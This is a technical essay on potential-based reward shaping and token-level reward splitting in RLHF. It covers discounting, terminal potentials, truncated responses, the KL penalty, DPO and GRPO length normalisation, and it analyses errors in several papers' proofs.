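| Method | Discount in the definitions | Discount in the proof | Discount in the listed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Based Credit | Above 0 and up to 1, "usually" 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RED | From 0 up to, but not including, 1 | 1 for the totals; any γ for the shaping argument | 1 |
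| SCAR | "Typically" 1 | 1 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues are the most careful of the three, since they state their proposition for a discount of 1. Their experimental comparison also depends on that setting. For a film review of 150 tokens, γ = 0.99 would have reduced the score to 22% of its value under the sparse reward and 52% under the even split, so the two training runs would have optimized different objectives.

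Li and colleagues define γ in a way that excludes the only value at which their token rewards are potential-based shaping for every reward model. Their formula and their code take plain differences between prefix scores, while the proof in their appendix uses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). These are different rewards unless γ = 1. Their table of settings lists γ = 1 for all six combinations of models and tasks, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the experiments. (The same table lists a value of 0.95 for λ, which belongs to the method of estimating advantages and isn't a discount on the objective.)

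Cao and colleagues state their theorem for a decision process with an unspecified γ, but set γ to 1 in the proof. The theorem is false for smaller values. Shapley values give equal shares to tokens that contribute equally, so if every token contributed equally to the reward model's score, SCAR would become the even split, and the example at γ = 0.8 would be a counterexample.

Anyone who reuses these methods with a different discount loses the guarantee without any error message. This is a practical risk because 0.99 is a common discount in other kinds of reinforcement learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use it, and so does *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model writes reward functions for similar grid tasks. The latter paper does not claim policy invariance, partly because the generated rewards "do not enforce the discount correction".

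Two other papers from 2026 explicitly require the return and the shaping term to use the same discount. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who suggest their length predictions as a potential but don't train with them, also require the potential to stay fixed while the policy learns. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) write that "the shaping discount must match the return discount", and they also require the potential to be zero at the end.

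Wu, Wang and Yao's formula gives the outcome reward at a fixed final turn, so discounting shrinks every outcome by the same factor and doesn't change which actions are best. This is a stronger result than is possible for text generation, where responses end at different positions and their scores shrink by different factors. Correct shaping therefore preserves the discounted ranking, in which "Yes, end" comes first at γ = 0.8, but can't restore the reward model's original ranking. To preserve that ranking as well, a developer could give every score at the length cap, however early the response ended, or leave γ at 1.

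## What happens to the guarantee when the response ends?

For a response of T tokens, the telescoping sum behind the 1999 theorem leaves only the first and last potentials:

shaped return = original return + γᵀ · Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The prompt fixes the first state, but the final state is the finished text, which depends on the policy's choices. Unless the final state's potential is zero, shaping adds a *leftover term*, γᵀΦ(final state), to the response's score.

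In the running example without discounting, suppose the finished reply "Yes, end" has potential 0.6 and "Yes, indeed, end" has potential 0.1. The other potentials are the usual prefix scores.

| Reply | Score | Terminal potential | Token rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, end | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3, 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Yes, indeed, end | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No, end | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4, 0.1 | −0.3 |

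The short reply is now the best one, as it is whenever its terminal potential exceeds the long reply's by more than 0.2, the gap between their scores. Checking the rewards one token at a time would not reveal the problem, because each reward equals the sparse reward plus Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

### Grześ's counterexample and remedy

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the reward for the last step is 1,000γ at the first goal and 100 + 10γ at the second. The agent therefore prefers the first goal, which has no reward of its own, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

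Ng, Harada and Russell left the shaping term undefined for steps that start in a goal state. Grześ points out that the goal's potential undermines the guarantee one step earlier, in the reward for arriving there. This matters for text because each complete response is a separate end state, and a model that scores finished text will usually give each one a different score.

Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping term from the last step. The 2017 paper rejects this because the potential of the next-to-last state is then left over in the total. In the running example, suppose the prefix score after "Yes, indeed" were 0.5 instead of 0.9. Without the last shaping term, "Yes, end" would total 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 and "Yes, indeed, end" would total 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.2, so the worse reply would get the higher total.

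The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if the function would otherwise give another value there. The last step then cancels any reward gained or lost as the potential changed along the way. A state where some runs end can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it.

Grześ also shows that, without discounting, any constant shared by all the goals is as safe as zero. With discounting, a shared positive constant would favour short responses, because γᵀ shrinks as responses get longer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general requirement that the leftover must not depend on the agent's actions, and describes zero as a standard way to meet it.

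*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves out this condition when it summarises the theorem as "The shaping cannot introduce sub-optimal behaviors", which is false for Grześ's two goals. Müller and Kudenko (2026) include the condition in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They learn a potential for robot tasks by asking a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal. The potential lies between 0 and 0.9 during an episode and is zero at terminal states. Since the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the shaped reward for the last step into it is still at least 0.1.

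### Responses that stop at the length limit

A language model's response ends when the model produces the end token or reaches the length limit. Reaching the limit is common early in training. At the start of training, about a tenth of the responses in *PAEC* (2026) reached its limit of 3,072 tokens, and about 40% of those in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reached its limit of about 8,000 tokens.

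A response that hits the token limit has no end token, so a program that zeroes the potential only at an end token will not zero it for that response. The reward the last token should get depends on what the sparse reward would have been. The table splits the score by prefix-score differences and assumes a limit of two tokens, which stops "Yes, indeed" before its end token.

| Reply and rule | Sparse reward | Last token's reward | Total |
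|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, end", finished normally | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "Yes, indeed", the reward model scores the fragment | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "Yes, indeed", a fixed 0 replaces the score | 0 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.5 |
| "Yes, indeed", a fixed −1 replaces the score | −1 | −1 − 0.8 = −1.8 | −1.5 |

In every row, the last token's reward is the sparse reward minus the prefix score just before it, and the total is the sparse reward minus 0.5.

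Suppose the developer gives cut-off responses a score of 0 but the program leaves the fragment's potential at 0.9. The last token then earns 0 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the reply totals 0.4 instead of −0.5. It beats "No, end", which totals −0.3, although the sparse reward ranks it lower. If the fragment's prefix score were above 1.0, the cut-off reply would also beat "Yes, end", and the best policy would be to keep writing until the limit.

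A different mistake is to replace the last token's reward, rather than the score, with the penalty. With a penalty of 0, "Yes" keeps its 0.3, "indeed" gets 0, and the reply totals 0.3. A program that computes a hindsight split after the response has ended avoids this by splitting the penalty in place of the score. For example, an even split of −1 over two tokens gives each token −0.5. If the program split the original score and then added the penalty at the end, the reply would receive both the score and the penalty.

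Developers use several such rules. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) expresses ordinary truncation as a reward that equals the score up to the limit and zero beyond it. It also describes ThinkPrune, which lowers the limit in stages from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048. A text of 3,072 tokens can therefore be the middle of a response in the first stage and the end of one in the second, so its potential has to change between stages. *MR. Judge* (2025), which trains a model to judge answers that may involve images, gives zero reward to any response over 1,024 tokens, however accurate.

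*DAPO* (2025) keeps the correctness score and adds a length penalty to it. The penalty falls steadily from 0 to −1 over a final stretch of tokens before the limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens and a stretch of 1,000, a 3,500-token response would lose 0.5. This penalty is easy to split over tokens, because subtracting 0.001 for each token after the 3,000th gives the same total and doesn't depend on later tokens.

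All these rules change the score itself and can change which response is best, usually on purpose. The guarantee is only that splitting the penalised score preserves that score's optimal policies, which may differ from those of the original score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues make this distinction for their length predictions. A direct length penalty changes what training optimises, but shaping with the same predictions and a zero terminal potential doesn't.

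Some developers leave cut-off responses out of the training update, which *DAPO* calls overlong filtering. There is then no total to match, but the constant in the prefix-score difference can still change which replies training favors. In the simplest training, which weights each response's update by its total, leaving a response out has the same effect as giving it a total of zero. Under the sparse reward, "No, end" has a total of 0.2, which is higher than the omitted reply's 0. Under the prefix-score difference, its total is −0.3, which is lower than 0, because only finished replies carry the −0.5. Subtracting the average total of the finished responses to the same prompt before each update removes the constant and prevents this reversal.

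Results in two reports favour penalising cut-off responses over omitting them. The Skywork report found that penalties made the model use tokens more efficiently and preserved its ability to improve in later stages. In the last stage of mathematics training in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the model trained with penalties scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher on four benchmark results at a limit of 32,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens it still led on all four, but by less than a point on two of them.

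Researchers disagree about whether a time limit counts as an ending. Grześ says it does, and so do Müller and Kudenko (2025). Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential when their agent runs out of time. With their discount factor and step limit, the leftover is at most about 4% of the largest potential, but without discounting it would not shrink.

Keeping the potential at the cut-off can be correct if the learning algorithm adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterward. Under shaping, the correct estimate is V − Φ, where V is the state's value under the original reward and Φ is its potential. The −Φ cancels the potential left over at the cut-off. A developer who scores a cut-off response as final adds no such estimate, so the potential there has to be zero.

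### A bonus for good reasoning

A theorem published in February 2026 shows what goes wrong when a proof overlooks the final state. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The program, called a verifier, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also train a *thinking reward model*, using pairs of correct solutions, to judge how well a solution is reasoned. The combined reward is

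r = v · (1 − α + α · q)

where v is the verifier's reward, q is the quality score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. Their Theorem 5.1 states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as v alone.

The running example contradicts it. Suppose the verifier accepts both "Yes" replies, and the short one has a quality score of 0.9 and the long one 0.3. The short reply then earns 0.98, the long one earns 0.86, and "No, end" earns 0. Under v alone, every policy that always opens with "Yes" is optimal, whether it then stops or adds "indeed". With the bonus, only the policy that always opens with "Yes" and then stops is optimal.

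The proof presents the bonus as potential-based shaping. It gives each unfinished solution a potential equal to its quality score if the final answer is correct, and zero otherwise. Zhang, Li and colleagues add up the shaping terms over a complete response, take the prompt's quality to be zero, and arrive at

γᵀ · v · (quality of the finished response)

This leftover term is used as the bonus. With a terminal potential of zero, the shaping terms would have added up to zero, leaving no bonus.

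Theorem 1 in their appendix, the formal version, has no terminal condition either. The conclusion of its proof, which follows the one-decision-at-a-time argument of the 1999 theorem, is that shaping lowers each action value by α times the quality of the current text. No reward remains once a response is finished, so the value there must be zero with or without shaping, but the formula gives minus α times the response's quality.

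The leftover term would cancel if the shaping rewards continued after the response ended. With γ below 1, a response that stayed in its final state would lose (1 − γ)Φ at every further step, and the discounted losses would add up to the leftover term. In training, the rewards stop at the last token, so the leftover term stays in the total reward as a bonus. A separate problem is that nobody can compute the potential from an unfinished solution without knowing whether the final answer will be correct.

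A weaker claim is true if the policy is free to choose any response: every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal under the verifier, because even the worst-reasoned correct answer earns 0.8 and a wrong one earns nothing. The bonus can still change the ranking of imperfect policies. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.882 on average, and one that is right 95% of the time with a quality of 0.3 earns 0.817. At α = 0.2, a policy can overtake a more accurate one only if its accuracy is more than 80% of the other's.

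The bonus seems to have helped because it changes the objective. The verifier treats all correct solutions as equal, and Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted training to distinguish between them. Across three models and two groups of benchmarks, adding the bonus raised average results by 2.0 to 3.9 points over training with the verifier alone, and these gains don't depend on the theorem.

### The case for a non-zero terminal potential

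Zeroing the potential protects the optimal policy but can hinder learning. In one of the grid tasks that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Their potential is negative along the way and zero at every ending, so shaping rewards a step into the lava just as it rewards a step to the goal. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava halfway to the goal earns about 0.5 from shaping, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

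The straight-line potential never makes entering the lava optimal, but it more than doubled deaths there early in training. A reward model whose prefix scores are all around −3 could cause a similar problem. The reward for the end token would be the score plus about 3, wherever the response ended, while the reward for any other token would be only the small difference between consecutive prefix scores. A policy early in training might therefore learn to stop too soon.

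Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) object to the zero rule for another reason in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. They train agents to navigate a building, using a simplified map of its rooms to estimate how close each position is to the goal. With a terminal potential of zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent got. If the final state keeps its ordinary potential, the return is higher when the agent stops closer to the goal.

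The same complaint applies to text. If a verifier gives 0 to every attempt at a hard problem, then under correct shaping each attempt's total reward is minus the prompt's potential, whether or not it made progress. A non-zero terminal potential would reward the progress, but it could also give a promising failure a higher total reward than a correct answer.

Cipollone and colleagues accept that risk during exploration and remove it from the result by training two learners at once. One receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The other learns from the same experience using only the original rewards, and supplies the final policy. They prove that this second learner converges to the optimal policy if the learning algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from another policy's actions. On an eight-room map, the agent learned noticeably better with the terminal potentials left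 in place than with them set to zero.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, reply that the second learner doubles the computation and may be unnecessary. They prove that in goal-reaching tasks, the leftover term preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the step limit. In other tasks, the best policy stays the best if episodes are long enough for discounting to make the term small. On the same eight-room map, a single learner with non-zero terminal potentials did better than the two-learner method.

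Neither result applies in the usual RLHF setting. Without discounting, the leftover term stays at full size however long the response is, and good responses end at many different texts instead of one goal. The two-learner method would avoid the bias, but it would require training a second language model on responses that the first one wrote.

Fading out the extra reward is an easier option. Behboudian and colleagues, as described by Forbes and colleagues, shrink the whole shaping term to zero during training, so the last phase uses only the original reward. A developer could do the same with the terminal potential alone, using it while correct answers are rare and removing it once the policy finds them regularly.

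## Does the guarantee survive the KL penalty?

The 1999 theorem compares policies under one fixed reward. The KL penalty isn't a fixed reward, because the charge for a token depends on the probability that the policy itself gives it. With the penalty and no discounting, training maximises

expected return − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the divergence between the policy and the reference model over whole responses. A split is still safe here if each response's total equals its score plus a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The penalty depends on the two models and not on the rewards, so switching to the split changes every policy's penalised return by c(x), and the best policy stays best. The argument also covers hindsight splits.

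The KL penalty changes which policy is best, and some reward changes that wouldn't affect the best policy without the penalty do affect it once the penalty is added.

### The best policy is now a mixture

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full. For one prompt, the objective is the policy's average of R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Define a candidate policy

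π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Put this into the objective and the reference model cancels, leaving

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy can't affect Z(x), and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimal policy.

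In the running example, let β = 1 and suppose the reference model gives each of the three replies probability 1/3. The optimal policy then writes "Yes, end" 37% of the time, "Yes, indeed, end" 46% and "No, end" 17%. The odds of the long "Yes" reply over the short one are exp(0.2) = 1.22. A policy that always writes the long reply, which was optimal without the penalty, has an expected reward of 1.2 − log 3, or about 0.10, after the KL penalty. The optimal mixture gets 0.88, and even the reference model gets 0.80.

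A smaller β shifts the optimal policy's probability toward responses with higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts. At 0.1, the odds in the example rise to 7.4.

### Which reward changes still cancel?

The formula depends on the rewards only through each response's total, so a split that preserves each response's total has the same optimal probabilities. Adding c(x) to every total multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. For example, the prefix-score difference changes the totals to 0.5, 0.7 and −0.3. Their exponentials are 1.65, 2.01 and 0.74, which again give probabilities of 37%, 46% and 17%.

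Li and colleagues cite this result from Rafailov and colleagues, who proved it and call two scores *equivalent* if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The arbitrary constant that reward-model training leaves in the scores is therefore harmless. Shifting scores so that they average zero for each prompt is also harmless, and Rafailov and colleagues attribute this practice to earlier work.

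Conversely, two scores with the same optimal policy at the same β must be equivalent, provided that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. This is because the equation for R(x, y) above recovers the score from the optimal policy, except for the term β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt.

Without the KL penalty, a bonus of 0.1 for the word "indeed" happened to leave the best reply unchanged. With the penalty at β = 0.1, the same bonus raises the odds of the long "Yes" reply over the short one from 7.4 to about 20 (e³). In general, an error of δ in one response's total multiplies its odds against every other response by exp(δ/β). An explanation method whose token values only roughly add up to the score can therefore distort the optimal policy without changing the order of any two totals.

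The same result holds beyond text. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the 1999 theorem to decision processes with a discounted penalty for departing from a reference policy. Shaping still lowers the penalised value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so it doesn't change the action probabilities. The paper also states a stronger necessity result than the original, that a term of any other form changes the optimal policy in every task, not just in some.

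### Scaling is no longer harmless

Doubling every score doesn't change the optimal policy when there is no KL penalty, but with the penalty it has the same effect as halving β, since 2R/β = R/(β/2). At β = 1, the odds of the long "Yes" reply over the short one rise from exp(0.2) = 1.22 to exp(0.4) = 1.49, and the probability of "No, end" falls from 17% to 7.5%. The optimal policy's divergence from the reference model rises from 0.07 to 0.21. At β = 0.1, the same odds rise from 7.4 to 55.

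*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast for a closely related objective, which rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference model. Under that objective, scaling the reward up tends to make the optimal policy less random, and scaling it down more random.

This matters for Attention Based Credit because the formula in its proposition counts the score twice. Chan and colleagues mention the KL penalty when they describe the usual RLHF reward, but they state and prove the proposition for the reward without it. With the penalty included, the proposition fails unless β is doubled too. A developer who didn't double β might attribute higher scores to the token rewards when some of the gain came from a weaker penalty.

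The mixture in their experiments is safe under the penalty because it keeps each response's total equal to its score, but their proof doesn't establish this. If the attention shares were potential-based shaping, giving them a weight of 0.8 would leave only a fifth of the score to weigh against the full penalty. This would be equivalent to multiplying β by five, and at β = 1 the odds in the example would drop to 1.04.

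### Can the formula be applied one token at a time?

The faulty step in the appendix of Li and colleagues is to apply the formula for π* to each token separately. Their Equation 12 gives the optimal probability of token a after text s as

π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where r(s, a) is the token's own reward and Z(s) makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one.

The correct version includes the value of what can follow, as *From r to Q* sets out. Let V(s) be the most that a policy can earn from text s onwards, counting both rewards and penalties, with V = 0 once the response has ended. Without discounting,

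Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next state)

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β), summed over the possible next tokens

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

The table shows both versions applied to the prefix-score difference at β = 1. The reference model still gives each reply probability 1/3, so it starts with "Yes" two thirds of the time. After "Yes", it stops or adds "indeed" with equal probability.

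| Choice | Token's own reward | Value of what follows | Q | Probability from Equation 12 | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" at the start | 0.3 | 0.305 | 0.605 | 80% | 83% |
| "No" at the start | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 20% | 17% |
| Stop after "Yes" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 52% | 45% |
| "indeed" after "Yes" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 48% | 55% |

Equation 12 makes the short "Yes" reply more likely than the long one, at 42% against 38%. The correct figures are 37% and 46%.

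The end token after "indeed" shows where the error comes from. It is the only possible token there, so its normaliser is exp(0.3), which cancels its reward of 0.3. That reward then has no influence on any choice, although it is the main reason to add "indeed".

Multiplying the token probabilities along a response gives the whole-response formula with the product of the token normalisers in place of Z(x). The two formulas would agree only if that product were the same for every response to the prompt, but it is 1.31 for "Yes, end", 1.76 for "Yes, indeed, end" and 1.24 for "No, end".

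Equation 12 shows the same fault with the sparse reward. The sparse reward and the prefix-score difference have the same optimum, so Equation 12 would give the same policy for both if it were correct. But with the sparse reward it gives the long reply a probability of only 18%, because writing "indeed" earns no immediate reward, while stopping earns 1.0 at once.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, found this problem in methods that leave the language model untrained and use a reward model to adjust its next-token probabilities as it writes. If the reward model gives zero to every unfinished text, these methods sample every token except the last as the reference model would, whereas RLHF generally changes the probabilities at every position. Rashid and colleagues train the reward model on unfinished texts instead. They prove that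 even then, each token's probability is proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for texts ending at that token and one for texts a token shorter. They accept this because computing the exact probabilities is intractable.

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a token formula much like Equation 12 but present it as the solution to a modified problem. They prove that the best results of the separate token problems add up to at least the best result for the whole response. To make the token problems solvable, they then treat the text so far as if it didn't depend on the policy, although the policy generated it.

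Although Equation 12 is wrong, the conclusion that Li and colleagues draw from it, that DPO implicitly splits the score over tokens, still follows from the correct equations. Rearranging them, as *From r to Q* does, gives

β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the token's reward after potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. Over a whole response, these shaped rewards add up to the total reward minus V(prompt), and V(prompt) cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. For "Yes, indeed, end", the three shaped rewards are about 0.22, 0.10 and 0, which add up to 0.7 − 0.38.

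With these rewards, every token normaliser equals one and Equation 12 is correct. But finding the rewards requires V, and so requires solving the problem first. This doesn't affect Li and colleagues' experiments with token rewards, because the training algorithms they used don't rely on Equation 12.

The correct token equations also assume that a token's reward is settled when the policy writes it, so they don't apply to hindsight splits. For example, the earlier hindsight split leaves 0.5 still to come if the model stops after "Yes" and 0.3 if it adds "indeed". A policy that weighed only those remaining rewards at β = 1 would give the long reply odds of exp(−0.2) = 0.82 over the short one. The split doesn't change the totals, so the optimal odds are still 1.22.

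### A per-token penalty with discounting

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* points out that applying the KL penalty to each token is equivalent to applying it to the whole response when γ = 1. When γ is lower, the penalties on later tokens shrink along with the rewards, and the whole-response formula no longer gives the optimal policy. The token-level equations still hold with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(next state).

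Adamczyk and colleagues' result applies here if the shaping term is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) and the potential is zero once the response ends. At γ = 0.8 and β = 1, the sparse reward makes stopping after "Yes" worth 1.0 and adding "indeed" worth 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the odds of adding "indeed" rather than stopping are exp(−0.04) = 0.96. Discounted shaping with the prefix scores lowers both values by 0.8, to 0.2 and 0.16, so the odds stay the same. Plain differences between prefix scores, without the discount, give 0.2 and 0.34, which raises the odds to 1.15.

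In long responses, discounting also changes where the optimal policy departs from the reference model. Under the sparse reward at γ = 0.99, a score that arrives with the 500th token counts for only 0.7% of its size when the policy chooses the first token, but the first token's KL penalty counts in full. The optimal policy therefore stays close to the reference model early on and departs from it mostly near the end. Discounted shaping doesn't change this pattern, but a split that gives much of the score early, without correcting for the discount, encourages earlier departures.

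## Which token-reward schemes fall outside the guarantee?

Without discounting, splitting a response's score over its tokens keeps the optimal policy if the parts add up to the score plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, and if the training algorithm treats the parts as rewards. Many schemes fail one of these conditions, sometimes because of a single line of code that runs after the split.

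### Parts that don't add up to the score

*Leave-one-out attribution* credits each word with the drop in score when it is deleted. "I like apples" scores 2.1, but the masked scores given earlier give credits of 0.4 for "I", 0.8 for "like" and 1.2 for "apples", which add up to 2.4. The credits exceed the score because an effect that needs several words together disappears when any one of them is removed, so each of those words gets credit for the whole effect.

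Words that repeat each other cause the opposite error. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to "Yes, indeed, end", 1.1 to "indeed, end", 1.0 to "Yes, end" and 0.1 to an empty reply. In the long reply, deleting "Yes" lowers the score by only 0.1 and deleting "indeed" lowers it by 0.2, because either word answers the question alone. In "Yes, end", deleting "Yes" lowers the score by 0.9. If the end token gets no credit, the short reply receives 0.9 in total and the long one 0.3, even though the reward model scores the long one higher. Giving the end token the missing amount, 0.1 in the short reply and 0.9 in the long one, makes each reply's credits sum to its score, and return equivalence then applies.

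A separately trained model that scores tokens, reasoning steps or whole responses has no built-in link to the original score either. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trains a small network that takes numerical summaries of the prompt and the finished response and outputs a number Φ(x, y). Training then uses R(x, y) + 0.3 · Φ(x, y), and a theorem in the paper states that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof writes Φ as a sum of potential differences along the response but does not set the terminal potential to zero, so Φ can change which response scores highest. For example, suppose R is 1.0 for "Yes, end" and 1.2 for "Yes, indeed, end", while Φ is 1.0 and 0.2. The totals are then 1.3 and 1.26, which puts the shorter reply ahead even though R is higher for the longer one.

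Chu adds a loss term that penalises Φ for departing from this form. The term can't make the bonus safe, because without discounting, any function of the finished response fits the form if the potential is zero on all unfinished text and Φ(x, y) at the end. The main loss also works against invariance. It falls when the combined reward ranks preferred responses above rejected ones, and a bonus equal for all responses to a prompt would leave it unchanged. Φ can therefore lower the loss only by copying the original score, which a further term discourages, or by changing how responses compare. The changed objective may well be better. Chu reports that the bonus raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%.

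Bonuses written by a person or a language model usually have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that even a one-time bonus can change which route an agent prefers, and that a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes. Suppose a programmer adds a bonus of 0.01 for each token of relevant explanation. An answer with 100 such tokens and a score of 1.0 gets a total reward of 2.0, while one with 300 and a score of 0.2 gets 3.2.

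Dividing the score by length has the opposite bias. It has the same effect as averaging the even split's token rewards, which put "Yes, end" ahead by 0.5 to 0.4. A widely used training algorithm also divides by length, but in a less obvious place.

### Changing the rewards after a valid split

Some programs start with a valid split but then change the token rewards so that the totals no longer match. Suppose that "Yes, indeed, end" scores 0.95 and that the prefix score drops to 0.6 after "indeed". The prefix-score differences are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.35, which total 0.45, compared with 0.5 for "Yes, end". If a programmer replaces negative rewards with zero, the longer reply's total rises to 0.65, above the shorter reply's 0.5. The model is then rewarded for recovering from a mistake but not penalized for making it, so it can get more reward by writing a bad sentence and then correcting it. The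 bicycle rewards of Randløv and Alstrøm had the same fault.

*Clipping* limits each token's reward to a fixed range, but a reply can still get a higher total by having more tokens. If the long reply has a final score of 0.95 and a prefix score of 0.85 after "indeed", its token rewards are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.1. Their total is 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 for "Yes, end". A limit of 0.1 per token reverses the order, giving the long reply 0.25 and "Yes, end" 0.2.

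A programmer may also standardise the rewards by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Dividing only rescales the rewards, although under a KL penalty even that changes the optimal policy. Subtracting the average from every token's reward is worse, because it lowers the total reward of longer responses more. In the even split of the three replies, the average over all seven tokens is 0.34, and subtracting it from each token puts "Yes, end" ahead of "Yes, indeed, end". Subtracting an average from each response's *total* is harmless.

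### Credits that weight the gradient

Policy-gradient training samples a response and then adjusts the probability of each token in it. Write ∇ log π(token t) for the change in the model's parameters that makes token t more probable. When a scheme pays rewards, the usual update for one response is the sum over all tokens of

(r̃ₜ + r̃ₜ₊₁ + … + r̃ₙ₋₁) · ∇ log π(token t)

Each token's coefficient includes all the rewards that come later. Other schemes multiply each token's term by its own weight σₜ and by one number A for the whole response, such as its score:

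σₜ · A · ∇ log π(token t)

In this second update, later credits don't count towards earlier tokens. The table shows both coefficients for the choice after "Yes". The last row is for a policy that chooses by coin flip.

| Credits | As rewards: stop | As rewards: "indeed" | As weights: stop | As weights: "indeed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
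| Prefix-score difference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| RUDDER's optimal redistribution | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

All four schemes favour "indeed" when their values are used as rewards, but the first three favour stopping when the values are used as weights. This happens even though the sparse reward and the even split add up to the score exactly. The sparse reward is the extreme case because the end token takes all the weight and no other choice gets a training signal.

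RUDDER's redistribution works either way because each credit already accounts for future reward. For every token after the first, the credit equals the token's advantage, which is a correct coefficient for a policy gradient.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents that act over several steps. After an episode, the same model rescores each token with written advice about the task in its context. They then subtract the average within each step, so that the step's credits add up to zero. They note that such credits can always be written as potential differences along a sampled step, but that policy invariance "would require a fixed Markov potential".

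If the credits were ordinary rewards, they would cancel out of every total. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore add a standardised version directly to each token's coefficient, where a zero total does not provide the guarantee. For example, let A be the score minus 0.8, the average score of the three replies. Stopping after "Yes" has a coefficient of 0.2, and adding "indeed" has 0.4. Credits of 0.3 for stopping and −0.2 for "indeed", with balancing amounts on other tokens, change these to 0.5 and 0.2, which reverses their order.

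### The dispute over dividing by length

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several responses to each prompt. It sets A to a response's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It also averages over each response's tokens, so every token has weight σₜ = 1/n.

In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) replace these equal weights with unequal ones. They cut a chain of reasoning into segments, estimate how much each segment raises the model's probability of producing the reference answer and the reference solution, and normalise the estimates into weights. They say the weights must add up to 1 to satisfy the return equivalence of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, which keeps the optimal policy the same. GRPO's weights of 1/n meet this condition. Dr. GRPO, a variant, divides by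 the maximum number of tokens M whatever the response's length, so its weights don't always add up to 1, and Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that it changes the optimal policy.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues instead that dividing by the response's own length introduces a bias. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes out the corrected version, in which A is just the score minus the group average and nothing is divided by length.

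A short calculation decides between them. The terms ∇ log π(token t) add up to ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes the whole response more probable. With a weight of 1/n on every token, the update is

(A/n) · ∇ log π(y | x)

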